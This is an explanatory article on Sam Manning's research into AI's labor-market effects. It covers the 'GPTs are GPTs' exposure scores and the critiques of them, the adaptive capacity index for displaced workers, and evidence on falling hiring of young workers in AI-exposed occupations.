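# Sam Manning on AI's labor-market effects and sharing AI's economic gains

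## Which jobs are exposed to language models: "GPTs are GPTs" and its critics

Sam Manning studies how artificial intelligence may change jobs and incomes, and how governments could respond. Manning is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research group, and a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. GovAI's profile *Sam Manning* also lists a master's degree in international and development economics, earlier research at OpenAI, and work on a randomized trial of a guaranteed income. In 2023 Manning worked at OpenAI and OpenResearch, a nonprofit.

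*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a widely used paper, estimated how much of American work a large language model could speed up. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and can write, summarize and answer questions. Manning wrote the paper with Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. The title is a pun, since GPT stands for both "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model, and "general-purpose technology", economists' term for a technology such as the steam engine that spreads through the whole economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

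### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labor economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A paralegal, for example, searches case law, summarizes documents, files papers with the court and talks to clients. A new tool may be good at one of these tasks and useless at the rest. Eloundou and colleagues write that it would be rare to find an occupation in which AI tools could do nearly all of the work.

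Knowing which tasks a tool can do isn't enough to predict what happens to the worker. Suppose a paralegal spends half of a 40-hour week on summaries, and a language model halves the time they take. The same work now takes 30 hours, so a law firm with a fixed amount of work needs a quarter fewer paralegal hours. But the work is also cheaper to do, and if clients respond by ordering over a third more of it, the firm needs more paralegal hours than before.

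The effect on a job also depends on which tasks the tool takes over. Automating the easy parts leaves work that demands more expertise, while automating the hard parts lets more people do the job, which may lower its pay. Klein Teeselink and Carey tested this in 2026 with hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), the study found that only automation that lowered the expertise a job needs predicted stagnant wages and job losses.

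Eloundou and colleagues define a job's exposure as the share of its tasks that a language model, alone or with added software, could help complete in half the time or less at equal quality. Exposure does not measure whether the worker gains or loses. It also differs from displacement, which means involuntary job loss. An exposed job may shrink, grow, or continue with its tasks rearranged.

### How the authors scored 19,265 tasks

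The data came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, their tasks and the skills they need. Eloundou and colleagues used a version covering 1,016 occupations, 19,265 tasks and 2,087 more general "work activities" that recur across occupations. The raters imagined a worker of average skill with access to OpenAI's best model, and decided whether the model would cut the time for a task by at least half with equal quality, meaning that whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped.

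Each task got one of three labels. E0 means no exposure, E1 means that the model alone could halve the time the task takes, and E2 means that halving the time would require additional software built on the model. In the instructions to raters, cleaning and repairing faulty equipment is E0 because it requires manual work. Applying theory to find new uses for computers is E1. Prescribing antihistamines is E2 because the model could suggest a diagnosis and write up the notes, but a doctor would still have to decide. Tasks that needed image capabilities had a separate label, which the authors later merged into E2. They called the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters found it easy to apply.

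Human raters labeled the general activities and a subset of the tasks. The authors took the plainly physical activities, and contractors experienced in reviewing the output of OpenAI's models did the rest. GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, rated every task in every occupation.

The labels add up to three scores for each occupation. If E1 and E2 stand for the shares of its tasks with those labels, then:

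- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

A job with ten equally weighted tasks, two rated E1 and four rated E2, has an alpha of 0.2, a beta of 0.4 and a zeta of 0.6. Alpha is a lower bound on exposure and zeta is an upper bound. Beta gives half credit to E2 tasks, which depend on software that someone has yet to build and pay for. "GPTs are GPTs" uses beta for its main results.

| Score | Ten-task example | Average occupation, human raters | Average occupation, GPT-4 | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed | Human–GPT-4 correlation |
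|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 3% | 0.22 |
| beta | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 19% | 0.59 |
| zeta | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 49% | 0.65 |

### What the 2023 scores showed

The two most quoted figures both use beta. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. These findings concern the models of 2023 and the software that people then expected to follow. "Half of the tasks" is a weighted count, so the ten-task job above, with a beta of 0.4, is not part of the 19%, even though a model could speed up six of its tasks in some way.

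Interpreters, survey researchers and public relations specialists ranked near the top of the human ratings. Thirty-four occupations, including dishwashers, stonemasons and short-order cooks, had no exposed tasks on any measure. Exposure also generally rose with pay, which earlier work on machine learning in general had not found, but the best-paid jobs were not the most exposed. The average human-rated beta was 0.06 in jobs that need little or no preparation, where median income was about $30,000, and 0.47 in jobs that need two to four years of preparation, where median income was about $77,000. It fell to 0.43 in jobs that need the most preparation. Frank and colleagues' *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) shows a similar pattern across 767 occupations, with the median wage rising with exposure up to a score of 0.4 to 0.5 and then falling.

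The version of *GPTs are GPTs* published in the journal *Science* in 2024 gives different numbers in its abstract. It reports that 1.8% of jobs have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, rising to just over 46% when current and likely future software is counted. These figures use alpha and zeta, the two ends of the range, and leave out the midpoint. The numbers differ between versions because the authors reported different scores, not because they changed their minds about AI. Most of the gap between 1.8% and 46% comes from tasks labeled E2.

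*Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms* (Labaschin, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2025) combined the occupation scores with data on how many people companies employ in each occupation. Companies with more technology workers and more staff with AI skills scored higher. For the average firm among 7,894 listed US companies, the exposed share of tasks was 17% on alpha, 47% on beta and 77% on zeta, so here too the result depends mostly on how much software gets built.

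### The weaknesses the authors named

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their annotators, though they knew language models well, came from a narrow range of occupations and mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to when they labeled it. The occupation matters because a single O*NET activity, carrying out financial transactions, covers both a casino cashier who cashes checks in person and an online merchant who emails confirmations.

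GPT-4's ratings depended on the wording of the prompt. Under a slightly different version of the rubric, the average score it gave across 750 occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

On alpha, the human and GPT-4 labels matched 81% of the time, but their correlation was only 0.22. The match rate was high largely because E1 was rare. Two raters who each gave E1 at random to about 15% of tasks would agree roughly three times in four. People and GPT-4 agreed on how much work a language model could speed up by itself, but hardly at all on which work. On beta, the correlation was 0.59, so a ranking of jobs by direct exposure deserves much less trust than a ranking by beta.

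Later usage records broadly match the 2023 exposure ratings. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) sorted the work people do with Claude, the company's language model, by those ratings. Tasks with the top rating accounted for 68% of use, and tasks rated as unexposed accounted for 3%.

The scores do much worse at distinguishing among exposed tasks. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, took only the tasks that GPT-4 had rated as exposed in some way and tested whether its scores ranked those with appreciable Claude use above those without it. The result was 0.54, on a measure where random guessing gets 0.5. The scores can be used to separate a paralegal's work from a stonemason's, but they are little help in distinguishing one office task from another.

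### Same rubric, different model

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) repeated the exercise with the same rubric and task descriptions, changing only the rater. They compared the original GPT-4 ratings with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Depending on the model, between 14% and 51% of the average job's tasks counted as exposed, and agreement between raters fell as low as 57%. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, one model put 3% of occupations in the high-exposure group and another put 51% there. The *Financial Times* reported in *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* that economists were 10% exposed by GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% by GPT-5's and 80% by Claude's.

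Progress probably explains some of the difference in ratings, since newer models can do more. But the lowest ratings came from Gemini 2.5 and the highest from Claude 4.5, which were released within a year of each other. As the *Financial Times* noted, Claude rated jobs that involve managing people, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated the same jobs very low. This looks more like a difference in how the models interpreted the question than a disagreement about how exposed the jobs are. The 2023 wording probably contributed, because it describes a model that can take in at most 2,000 words and has no information about the past year. A newer model may rate tasks for that system or for one much closer to itself.

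The instability also affects research on employment. Yin and colleagues used each model's scores to run the same comparison of employment before and after the arrival of AI in more and less exposed places. At county level, changing only the model that supplied the scores moved the estimated effect of exposure from significantly negative to slightly positive and statistically insignificant. An estimate based on one model's scores could therefore have the wrong sign.

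The exposure levels in "GPTs are GPTs" are not reliable enough for 19%, or any other single share, to be quoted as a fact about the labor market. The reliability of its ranking of occupations is harder to judge. Yin has said that the models' rankings barely correlate, yet *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compared nine model raters and found rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven open-weight models an updated rubric and retrieved evidence about each task, and the resulting index ranked occupations much as GPT-4 had in 2023, with a correlation of 0.91. This may be partly because averages are more reliable than single raters. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, reliability rose from 0.75 with one model to 0.96 with nine.

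The 0.91 correlation applies when E2 tasks get half credit, as in beta. When only direct exposure counts, it drops to 0.54, so the weakness in alpha that human raters revealed in 2023 appeared again with different raters three years later. Scores for individual occupations can also change a lot. Court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

Mouchel and colleagues also used the old GPT-4 ratings to count the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5, varying only the credit given to E2. The count is 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit. Data can't settle which count is right, because choosing the weight means deciding how much to count software that doesn't exist yet.

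In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin proposes publishing the range of exposure scores across models instead of a single number, but does not call for an end to the scores. The proposal seems right and easy to carry out.

### A measure of AI, or of office work?

Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, raised the possibility that the scores mostly measure how much a job depends on thinking and how little on manual skill, something economists could measure long before ChatGPT. Adding more raters wouldn't fix this problem. Across 773 occupations, Rai compared three exposure scores with indices of cognitive and manual ability. The GPT-4 score from *GPTs are GPTs* had a correlation of 0.70 with cognitive ability and −0.83 with manual ability. An older index, built from people's judgments of how AI applications relate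 to human abilities, showed much the same pattern. Michael Webb's score, built from the text of AI patents, did not, and was almost unrelated to the other two.

A good measure should show some of this correlation, because language models work with text and cannot do physical tasks. A correlation of 0.70 also leaves about half of the variation unshared. Eloundou and colleagues had also found a pattern within cognitive work that a simple index of cognitive content would not produce, with higher exposure where programming and writing matter more and lower exposure where science and critical thinking do.

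Webb's patent-based score is not a strong alternative either. Rai says its own validity is untested. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines several sources into one corrected exposure score, which correlates at 0.96 with ratings by GPT-4 and GPT-5 and at 0.07 with Webb's score. This comparison is biased toward the model ratings because the corrected score draws on model ratings, but it gives no reason to prefer Webb's score.

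Rai's criticism is stronger on wages and on cause and effect. When Rai controlled for how much thinking jobs demand, the more exposed jobs paid *less*. So the finding that better-paid jobs are more exposed is true as a description, but it mostly restates that office work pays better than manual work. Studies that compare exposed with unexposed occupations over time have a similar problem. They may attribute to AI the effects of anything else that hit office work in those years, such as a turn in the business cycle. Rai found that one such pattern, a divergence in wages that began *before* ChatGPT, shrank to almost nothing under the same control. The scores are still a sound guide to where language models could be useful, but causal studies that use them as a stand-in for AI need that control.

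### From research into policy

Lund and colleagues, of the research group Cohere Labs, reviewed work from 2024 to 2026 that built on the scores. They selected their examples, so the review shows how later users can drop the 2023 paper's warnings but not how often they do. One of the studies, by Heck and colleagues, never cites the 2023 paper. It takes its exposure data from two later works that built on the scores, one of them Manning's research on workers' adaptive capacity, so a reader would have to go back two steps to find the original limitations.

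The most obvious of these is the passage of time. In 2023, summarizing a long document or looking up current facts online counted as E2 because it needed extra software. The rubric that Mouchel and colleagues wrote for 2026 treats web browsing and ordinary office software as part of the basic system. Some tasks that were E2 in 2023 are therefore E1 today, but the old scores still count them at half weight.

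O*NET describes American jobs, which makes it harder to apply to other countries. Lund and colleagues point to a Danish study that could use only occupations with a clean match in the international classification, and to a British one that had to assume which occupations were equivalent. O*NET also has no separate category for data workers, the people, often in poorer countries, who label training data for AI companies.

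A deeper problem is the assumption that a list of tasks captures how people actually work. Eloundou and colleagues conceded that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if it doesn't. Lund's group describes a 2026 model by Demirer and colleagues that treats work as a chain of steps, with AI taking over consecutive ones. Under this model, two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks can have quite different prospects, depending on whether those tasks are next to each other. The raters' disagreements also suggest that task lists are inadequate. Yin and colleagues found that raters disagreed most about supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work, where judgment and personal relationships are hardest to list as tasks.

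The Bureau of Labor Statistics is one official user that has kept the caveats. Its overview of AI exposure measures lists *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) with the label "theoretical exposure". The label is fair, and a policymaker who took it literally would use the scores to decide where to look first and would want other evidence before funding anything. The scores also describe occupations rather than individual workers. A 30-year-old paralegal who has savings and lives in a large city gets the same score as a 60-year-old paralegal who has no savings and lives in a small town, though losing the job would affect them very differently.

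## Which workers could cope with losing their jobs: the adaptive capacity index

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Manning and Tomás Aguirre, his colleague at GovAI, tried to measure which workers would suffer most if exposure to AI led to job loss. They define adaptive capacity as workers' ability to move to new work with little loss of welfare if they are displaced. They don't try to predict who will be displaced, and they write that no strong measure of that risk exists yet.

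Job loss is costly even in ordinary times. Between January 2023 and December 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By January 2026, 66% of them were working again.

### What helps after a layoff

Manning and Aguirre chose the four components of their index because earlier research linked each one to how people fare after a layoff.

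Net liquid wealth is a worker's total wealth minus equity in homes, businesses and vehicles, and minus unsecured debt. Savings let people keep paying their bills and spend longer looking for a suitable job. In a Danish study that Manning and Aguirre cite, households that lost a job cut their spending by 30% of the lost income, and half of their own cushion against the loss came from liquid balances.

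Skill transferability measures how well a worker's skills suit other occupations. In one study, a 10-percentage-point increase in transferability was associated with earnings losses that were 1% to 4% smaller.

Local labor market density is the number of workers per square mile in the places where people in an occupation tend to live. Swedish workers in sparsely populated areas lost substantially more earnings after a layoff than those in dense areas, even after researchers accounted for many other characteristics of the workers and their employers.

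The index gives an occupation a lower score if more of its workers are 55 or over. Americans aged 55 to 64 who lost their jobs were 16 percentage points less likely to find work again than those aged 35 to 44.

Later evidence supports including age and density in the index. Goldman Sachs economists followed more than 20,000 Americans using four decades of data. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects* that, among workers who lost their jobs to technology, younger, college-educated and urban workers had about half the cumulative earnings losses of the others over the next ten years.

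### How the index works

Transferability takes the most work to calculate. Manning and Aguirre started with O\*NET's ratings of how important each skill and work activity is in each occupation, and converted them to percentiles so that all of them were on one scale. For every pair of occupations they then calculated a similarity, which is high when the two jobs need much the same mix of skills. The transferability of occupation *i* is its average similarity to the other occupations *j*:

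T_i = Σ_j [e_j × s_ij × (1 + g_j)] / Σ_j [e_j × (1 + g_j)]

Here e_j is the number of people who work in occupation *j*, s_ij is its similarity to occupation *i*, and g_j is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for it from 2024 to 2034. Occupations with more workers or faster projected growth therefore get more weight.

Suppose a worker could move to only two occupations, each employing 2 million people. One has a similarity of 0.9 to the worker's current occupation and is expected to shrink by 10%, and the other has a similarity of 0.5 and is expected to grow by 10%. Transferability is then (2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 × 1.1) / (2 × 0.9 + 2 × 1.1), or 0.68. Without the growth projections it would be 0.70, so even a fairly large difference in projected growth barely changes the result.

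To combine the components, Manning and Aguirre capped extreme values and measured each component in standard deviations from the average. They reversed the sign for age, averaged the four numbers with equal weights, and converted the result to a percentile of the workforce. A score of 0.75 means the average worker in the occupation has more adaptive capacity than 75% of US workers.

The score is purely relative, so it doesn't measure how much money a displaced worker would lose or how long a job search would take. If everyone's savings doubled, the scores would hardly change, and a quarter of workers would still be in the bottom quarter. Each occupation also gets a single score, so the two paralegals still get the same one.

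### Most exposed workers score well, and clerical staff do not

The analysis covers 356 occupations that employ 95.9% of the US workforce. Manning and Aguirre measured exposure with the unstable beta score from "GPTs are GPTs", and found a positive correlation of 0.50 between exposure and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, were in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, those two numbers would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million.

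Web designers, marketing managers and financial analysts are highly exposed to AI but have adaptive capacity scores of 99 or 100 out of 100. The 6.1 million vulnerable workers are mostly clerical, and over four-fifths of them work in three occupations: general office clerks, secretaries and administrative assistants, and medical secretaries. About 86% of the vulnerable workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a 2026 summary by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

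The history of office work gives some reason to worry about this group. Allison Elias of the University of Virginia, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *See which jobs are most threatened by AI* (2026), found that secretaries often hoped new technology would free them for higher-level work, but employers often expected more work for the same pay or less.

Wealth and density account for most of the correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity. Exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with net liquid wealth and 0.43 with density, but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Its correlation with the share of older workers is 0.15, which slightly lowers the capacity of exposed occupations. With equal weights, these figures imply that wealth and density contribute about 0.47 to the overall correlation of 0.50, while transferability adds 0.10 and age subtracts 0.07. The encouraging result is therefore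 largely due to exposed jobs tending to be office jobs held by people who have savings and live in cities, and much less to those workers' skills.

The evidence on how much wealth helps laid-off workers is mixed. Savings clearly make a layoff easier to cope with, but Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that savings may not lead to a better-paid job. In one study they cite, severance pay worth two months' earnings let people search for longer but did not raise their later wages by an economically significant amount.

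The geographic differences are small. Across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas, the share of workers in vulnerable occupations ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and in nine out of ten areas it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Carson City, Nevada, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. San Jose, at 2.9%, is well below the average of 3.9%. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* says the even spread of clerical work may be good news, because people who lose such jobs might still find other work nearby. Competition from Chinese imports, by contrast, hit some local economies far harder than others.

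### A small change in the cut-off changes who counts

To count as vulnerable, an occupation needs an exposure score in the top quarter, which begins at 46%, and a capacity score in the bottom quarter. These sharp cut-offs produce odd comparisons. All 2.5 million general office clerks are in the group, with 50% exposure and a capacity score of 22. Interpreters fall just outside it because their capacity score is 29, even though their exposure is 82%.

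Manning and Aguirre also give a continuous vulnerability score, which they use to shade a chart:

vulnerability = √[(1 − capacity) × exposure]

For interpreters this is √(0.71 × 0.82), or 0.76. For office clerks it is √(0.78 × 0.50), or 0.62. On this measure, interpreters are worse placed than all ten occupations in the vulnerable group.

| Occupation | Exposure | Capacity (out of 100) | Workers | In the vulnerable group? | Vulnerability score |
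|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 | No | 0.76 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million | Yes | 0.71 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 | Yes | 0.69 |
| Legal secretaries | 75% | 37 | 155,000 | No | 0.69 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 | No | 0.64 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million | Yes | 0.62 |

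Raising the capacity cut-off from 25 to just above 30 would add about 1.3 million people to the total, most of them receptionists. The total also depends on how the data are put together. In another version of the study, which covers 300 occupations, Manning and Aguirre counted 3.3 million vulnerable workers instead of 6.1 million. The clerical pattern was the same in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than either total. These choices would matter if governments used the index to decide who qualifies for help, which Manning and colleagues suggest considering.

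The overall correlation is more robust. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026) rebuilt the index for 388 occupations, replacing the commercial data on density with public data, and got a correlation of 0.47. But it used the same four components, so it confirms the calculation without testing the idea behind the index. A harder test would check whether people laid off from high-scoring occupations recover better.

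### Papanikolaou's objections

Dimitris Papanikolaou, an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, commented on a September 2025 draft in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers in the US Labor Market”*. Papanikolaou (2025) mainly argues that exposure and displacement do not always go together, because an exposed occupation may not shrink and people in a growing occupation may still lose out. Papanikolaou co-wrote the studies behind both arguments.

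In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) used résumés to work out which AI applications companies were building between 2010 and 2023, and matched them to the tasks of each occupation. Demand fell for occupations with higher average exposure to AI, but it held up better when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could spend the time they saved on the others. For example, software that files expense reports gives an economist more time for economics, whereas a chatbot that handles most of a customer service agent's work threatens the agent's job.

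A one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its employer's workforce by about 14.5% over five years, while the same increase in concentration raised that share by about 7.5%. Companies that adopted AI also grew faster, so the overall effect on employment was modest.

The beta score doesn't distinguish concentrated exposure from exposure spread across a job. An occupation with ten E2 tasks has a beta of 0.5, the same as one with five E1 tasks and five E0 tasks, even though all ten tasks are exposed in the first and only five in the second. The data used by Hampole and colleagues also mostly predate generative AI. If newer systems can handle more of the tasks in each job, exposure will be less concentrated and workers will have fewer unexposed tasks to shift to.

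For the second argument, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) linked the text of patents to the earnings records of individual Americans from 1978 to 2016. It separated labor-saving technologies, which relate to routine tasks, from labor-augmenting ones, which relate to non-routine tasks. Workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving technologies earned 2.2% to 2.9% less over the next five years than workers with median exposure.

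Labor-augmenting technologies raised employment in the occupations they affected, but people already in those jobs lost 1% to 1.7% of their earnings. The gains went to newcomers, who probably had skills that the existing workers lacked. Telephone operators had a similar experience in the last century. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that operators who lost their jobs to automatic switching were far more likely than their peers to end up in lower-paid work or never work again, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Within years, though, younger women were finding jobs as secretaries and in restaurants.

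These findings make the 26.5 million look a little less safe. Kogan and colleagues found that the losses from labor-augmenting technology fell mainly on older workers and those who earned more than their peers in the same job, perhaps because their pay reflected skills tied to the old way of working. Manning and Aguirre cite a study in which workers with bachelor's degrees took a 20% pay cut after displacement, compared with 3% for high school dropouts, although the Swedish research found that more educated workers lost less. A high capacity score is good evidence that a financial analyst could pay the rent while looking for work, but weaker evidence that the next job would pay as well.

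In the January 2026 paper, Manning and Aguirre answer the main objection by limiting their claim. They write that a vulnerable occupation is one where job loss would be costly *if* it happened. That seems a fair answer, but it means the 6.1 million figure can't be used as a forecast of job losses.

Papanikolaou also questioned the index's weights and how it treats housing and age. Home equity is hard to spend quickly and can tie people to one place, but it is also the main form of saving for many households, so Papanikolaou suggested trying a version that includes it. Manning and Aguirre's list of the kinds of alternatives tested in their appendix doesn't mention home equity. Including it might raise the scores of clerical workers who own a home but have little cash, though it would also raise the scores of many professionals.

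Papanikolaou pointed out that younger workers have more future earnings to lose. In the January version, Manning and Aguirre accept that a small setback early in a career can compound, and they test an alternative that uses the share of workers under 25. Their main index still counts only workers aged 55 or over. They cite Kogan and colleagues in support, but only their result for labor-augmenting technology. For labor-saving technology, which is more likely to eliminate jobs, the same study found no clear age pattern. It also compared workers aged 25 to 55, so it provides little evidence about the older workers the index counts.

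The equal weights are harder to defend. Papanikolaou argued that each component should count according to how much it protects people after a layoff. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity, and also tested a statistical method that sets the weights by how the components vary together. But two components can vary together without either offering much protection. A better approach, which Manning and Aguirre mention but leave to future research, is to estimate the weights from what happened to people after real layoffs. They report that the positive correlation and the clerical pattern hold under the alternatives they tried. According to the Brookings summary, results for individual occupations are more sensitive to such changes.

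### When many occupations change at once

The most serious limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that most of the evidence behind the index comes from localized layoffs, where one employer cuts jobs while similar work remains available elsewhere.

Two findings suggest that evidence from ordinary layoffs may understate the cost of losing a job to AI. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They argue that new jobs in a worker's old occupation require new skills, and people who lack them move to lower-paid occupations where their existing skills are still useful. The Goldman Sachs economists found that the real earnings of workers who lost their jobs to technology grew 5 percentage points less over ten years than those of other displaced workers.

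Transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the whole economy, could also remove the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. A secretary scores higher on the index for having skills similar to a payroll clerk's, but the same software might replace both workers. Manning and Aguirre give the example of clerical workers moving into child care in large numbers, which could make life harder for child care workers even though AI can do little of their work. If whole sets of skills lost their value in many occupations at once, having highly transferable skills today might help very little, and savings would help only until they ran out.

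## Preparing for effects that cannot be predicted: measurement and worker support

Researchers cannot use exposure scores or the adaptive capacity index to forecast how many people will lose their jobs, or when. In *Predicting AI’s Impact on Work* (2024), Manning asked whether researchers could do better and concluded that they were "not yet in a position to make reliable predictions". Much of Manning's policy work therefore addresses what a government should do while it can't predict AI's effects on jobs.

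### Why automation evaluations don't forecast job loss

An automation evaluation is a test or study meant to predict which work an AI system could take over. Manning's essay discusses two main kinds. Exposure studies, such as "GPTs are GPTs", rate written descriptions of tasks. They cover the whole economy but rely on judgment rather than observation of AI doing the work. Productivity experiments give an AI tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with colleagues who don't have it. In one experiment, people completed professional writing tasks in 40% less time and the quality rose by 18%. In another, programmers completed a coding task in 55.8% less time. These experiments measure actual work, but they are expensive and each covers only a few tasks.

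Neither method can predict wages or employment, because both leave out most of what happens between a task getting faster and a job being lost. As with the paralegals, much depends on whether demand grows as the work gets cheaper, and a list of tasks can miss a lot of what a job involves. Companies may also take years to retrain staff and change their processes, and the next model may do what the current one can't. Finally, Manning points out that the same thing can be made in new ways. Electric light, for example, made tending gas lamps unnecessary without performing any of the tasks involved. A job could therefore disappear even if AI is useless at every task in it, and exposure scores would not show that the job was at risk.

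Manning suggested that researchers could improve their methods by running much larger experiments, adding demand and costs to their economic models, or having AI systems do samples of real work unaided and grading the results. The last approach has advanced fastest. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports that by 2025 AI systems could match or beat up to 47% of industry professionals on one set of economically valuable tasks. This result still measures only performance on tasks, so it doesn't show how employment will change.

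The most promising idea is to compare hiring at firms that have a new AI model with hiring at firms still waiting for it, which is possible because AI companies often release models to some customers before others. The comparison is fair only if the early firms resemble the rest, which a developer could ensure by choosing them at random.

Manning concedes in a footnote that better foresight might not lead to better policy, since economic policy is contested and full of trade-offs.

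### From what AI could do to what people use it for

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic tried to narrow the gap with a measure called observed exposure. A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people already use Claude for it at work often enough. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks that Claude only assists with get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes.

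Suppose a job is split equally between four tasks. People fully automate the first with Claude, get its help with the second, and never use it for the third, though a model could do it. No model can do the fourth. The job's observed exposure is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 37.5%. If a model alone could halve the time for the first three tasks, the job's beta score would be 75%.

The gap is often wider in practice. For computer and mathematical occupations, beta was 94% and observed exposure was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of workers had none. The measure covers only one company's product, which programmers use heavily, so it probably overstates their exposure relative to other workers'.

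The Bureau of Labor Statistics' growth forecasts to 2034 were 0.6 points lower for occupations with 10 percentage points more observed exposure. Beta had no such relationship with the forecasts. This is weak support because it compares one forecast with another, and Anthropic itself notes that the Bureau's past projections added little to a simple extrapolation of trends.

Massenkoff and McCrory also looked at unemployment, using the government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey. Since the release of ChatGPT, unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers had risen slightly compared with workers with no exposure, but the difference was indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a change of about one percentage point, but could have missed a smaller one. It would have detected a white-collar recession that raised these workers' unemployment rate from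 3% to 6%.

### Fewer young people hired, and a dispute over why

The clearest change so far is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. In the November 2025 version of their study, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to that of their peers in less exposed ones, after controlling for firm-wide shocks. Experienced workers saw no such fall.

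The same team's update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), put the gap at 19% in June 2026, up from 15% on the same measure a year earlier. Employment of young workers had fallen by about 11% since November 2022 in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations rather than job losses in the exposed ones.

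Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from layoffs. Other data support this. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the rate at which young people started jobs in highly exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a November study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs but weren't losing jobs faster. In France, Banque de France's *Generative AI* reported in October 2026 that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, while total employment at firms that use AI intensively was no different from other firms'.

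It is much harder to say whether AI caused this. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and companies that had overhired during the pandemic were cutting back. Brookings cites a study by Iscenko and Millet in which job postings in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations. The gap is also concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work, which interest rates wouldn't explain.

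But they also list serious weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education. The divergence partly predates generative AI and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. With better data processing, the estimates that control for a firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices, and the 16% figure depended on such a control. They call their results descriptive and don't claim to have measured AI's effect.

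In *Aggregate or Structural?*, an August brief from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) find that unemployed people's chances of finding work fell most for those with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. Yet workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an "important but not dominant factor".

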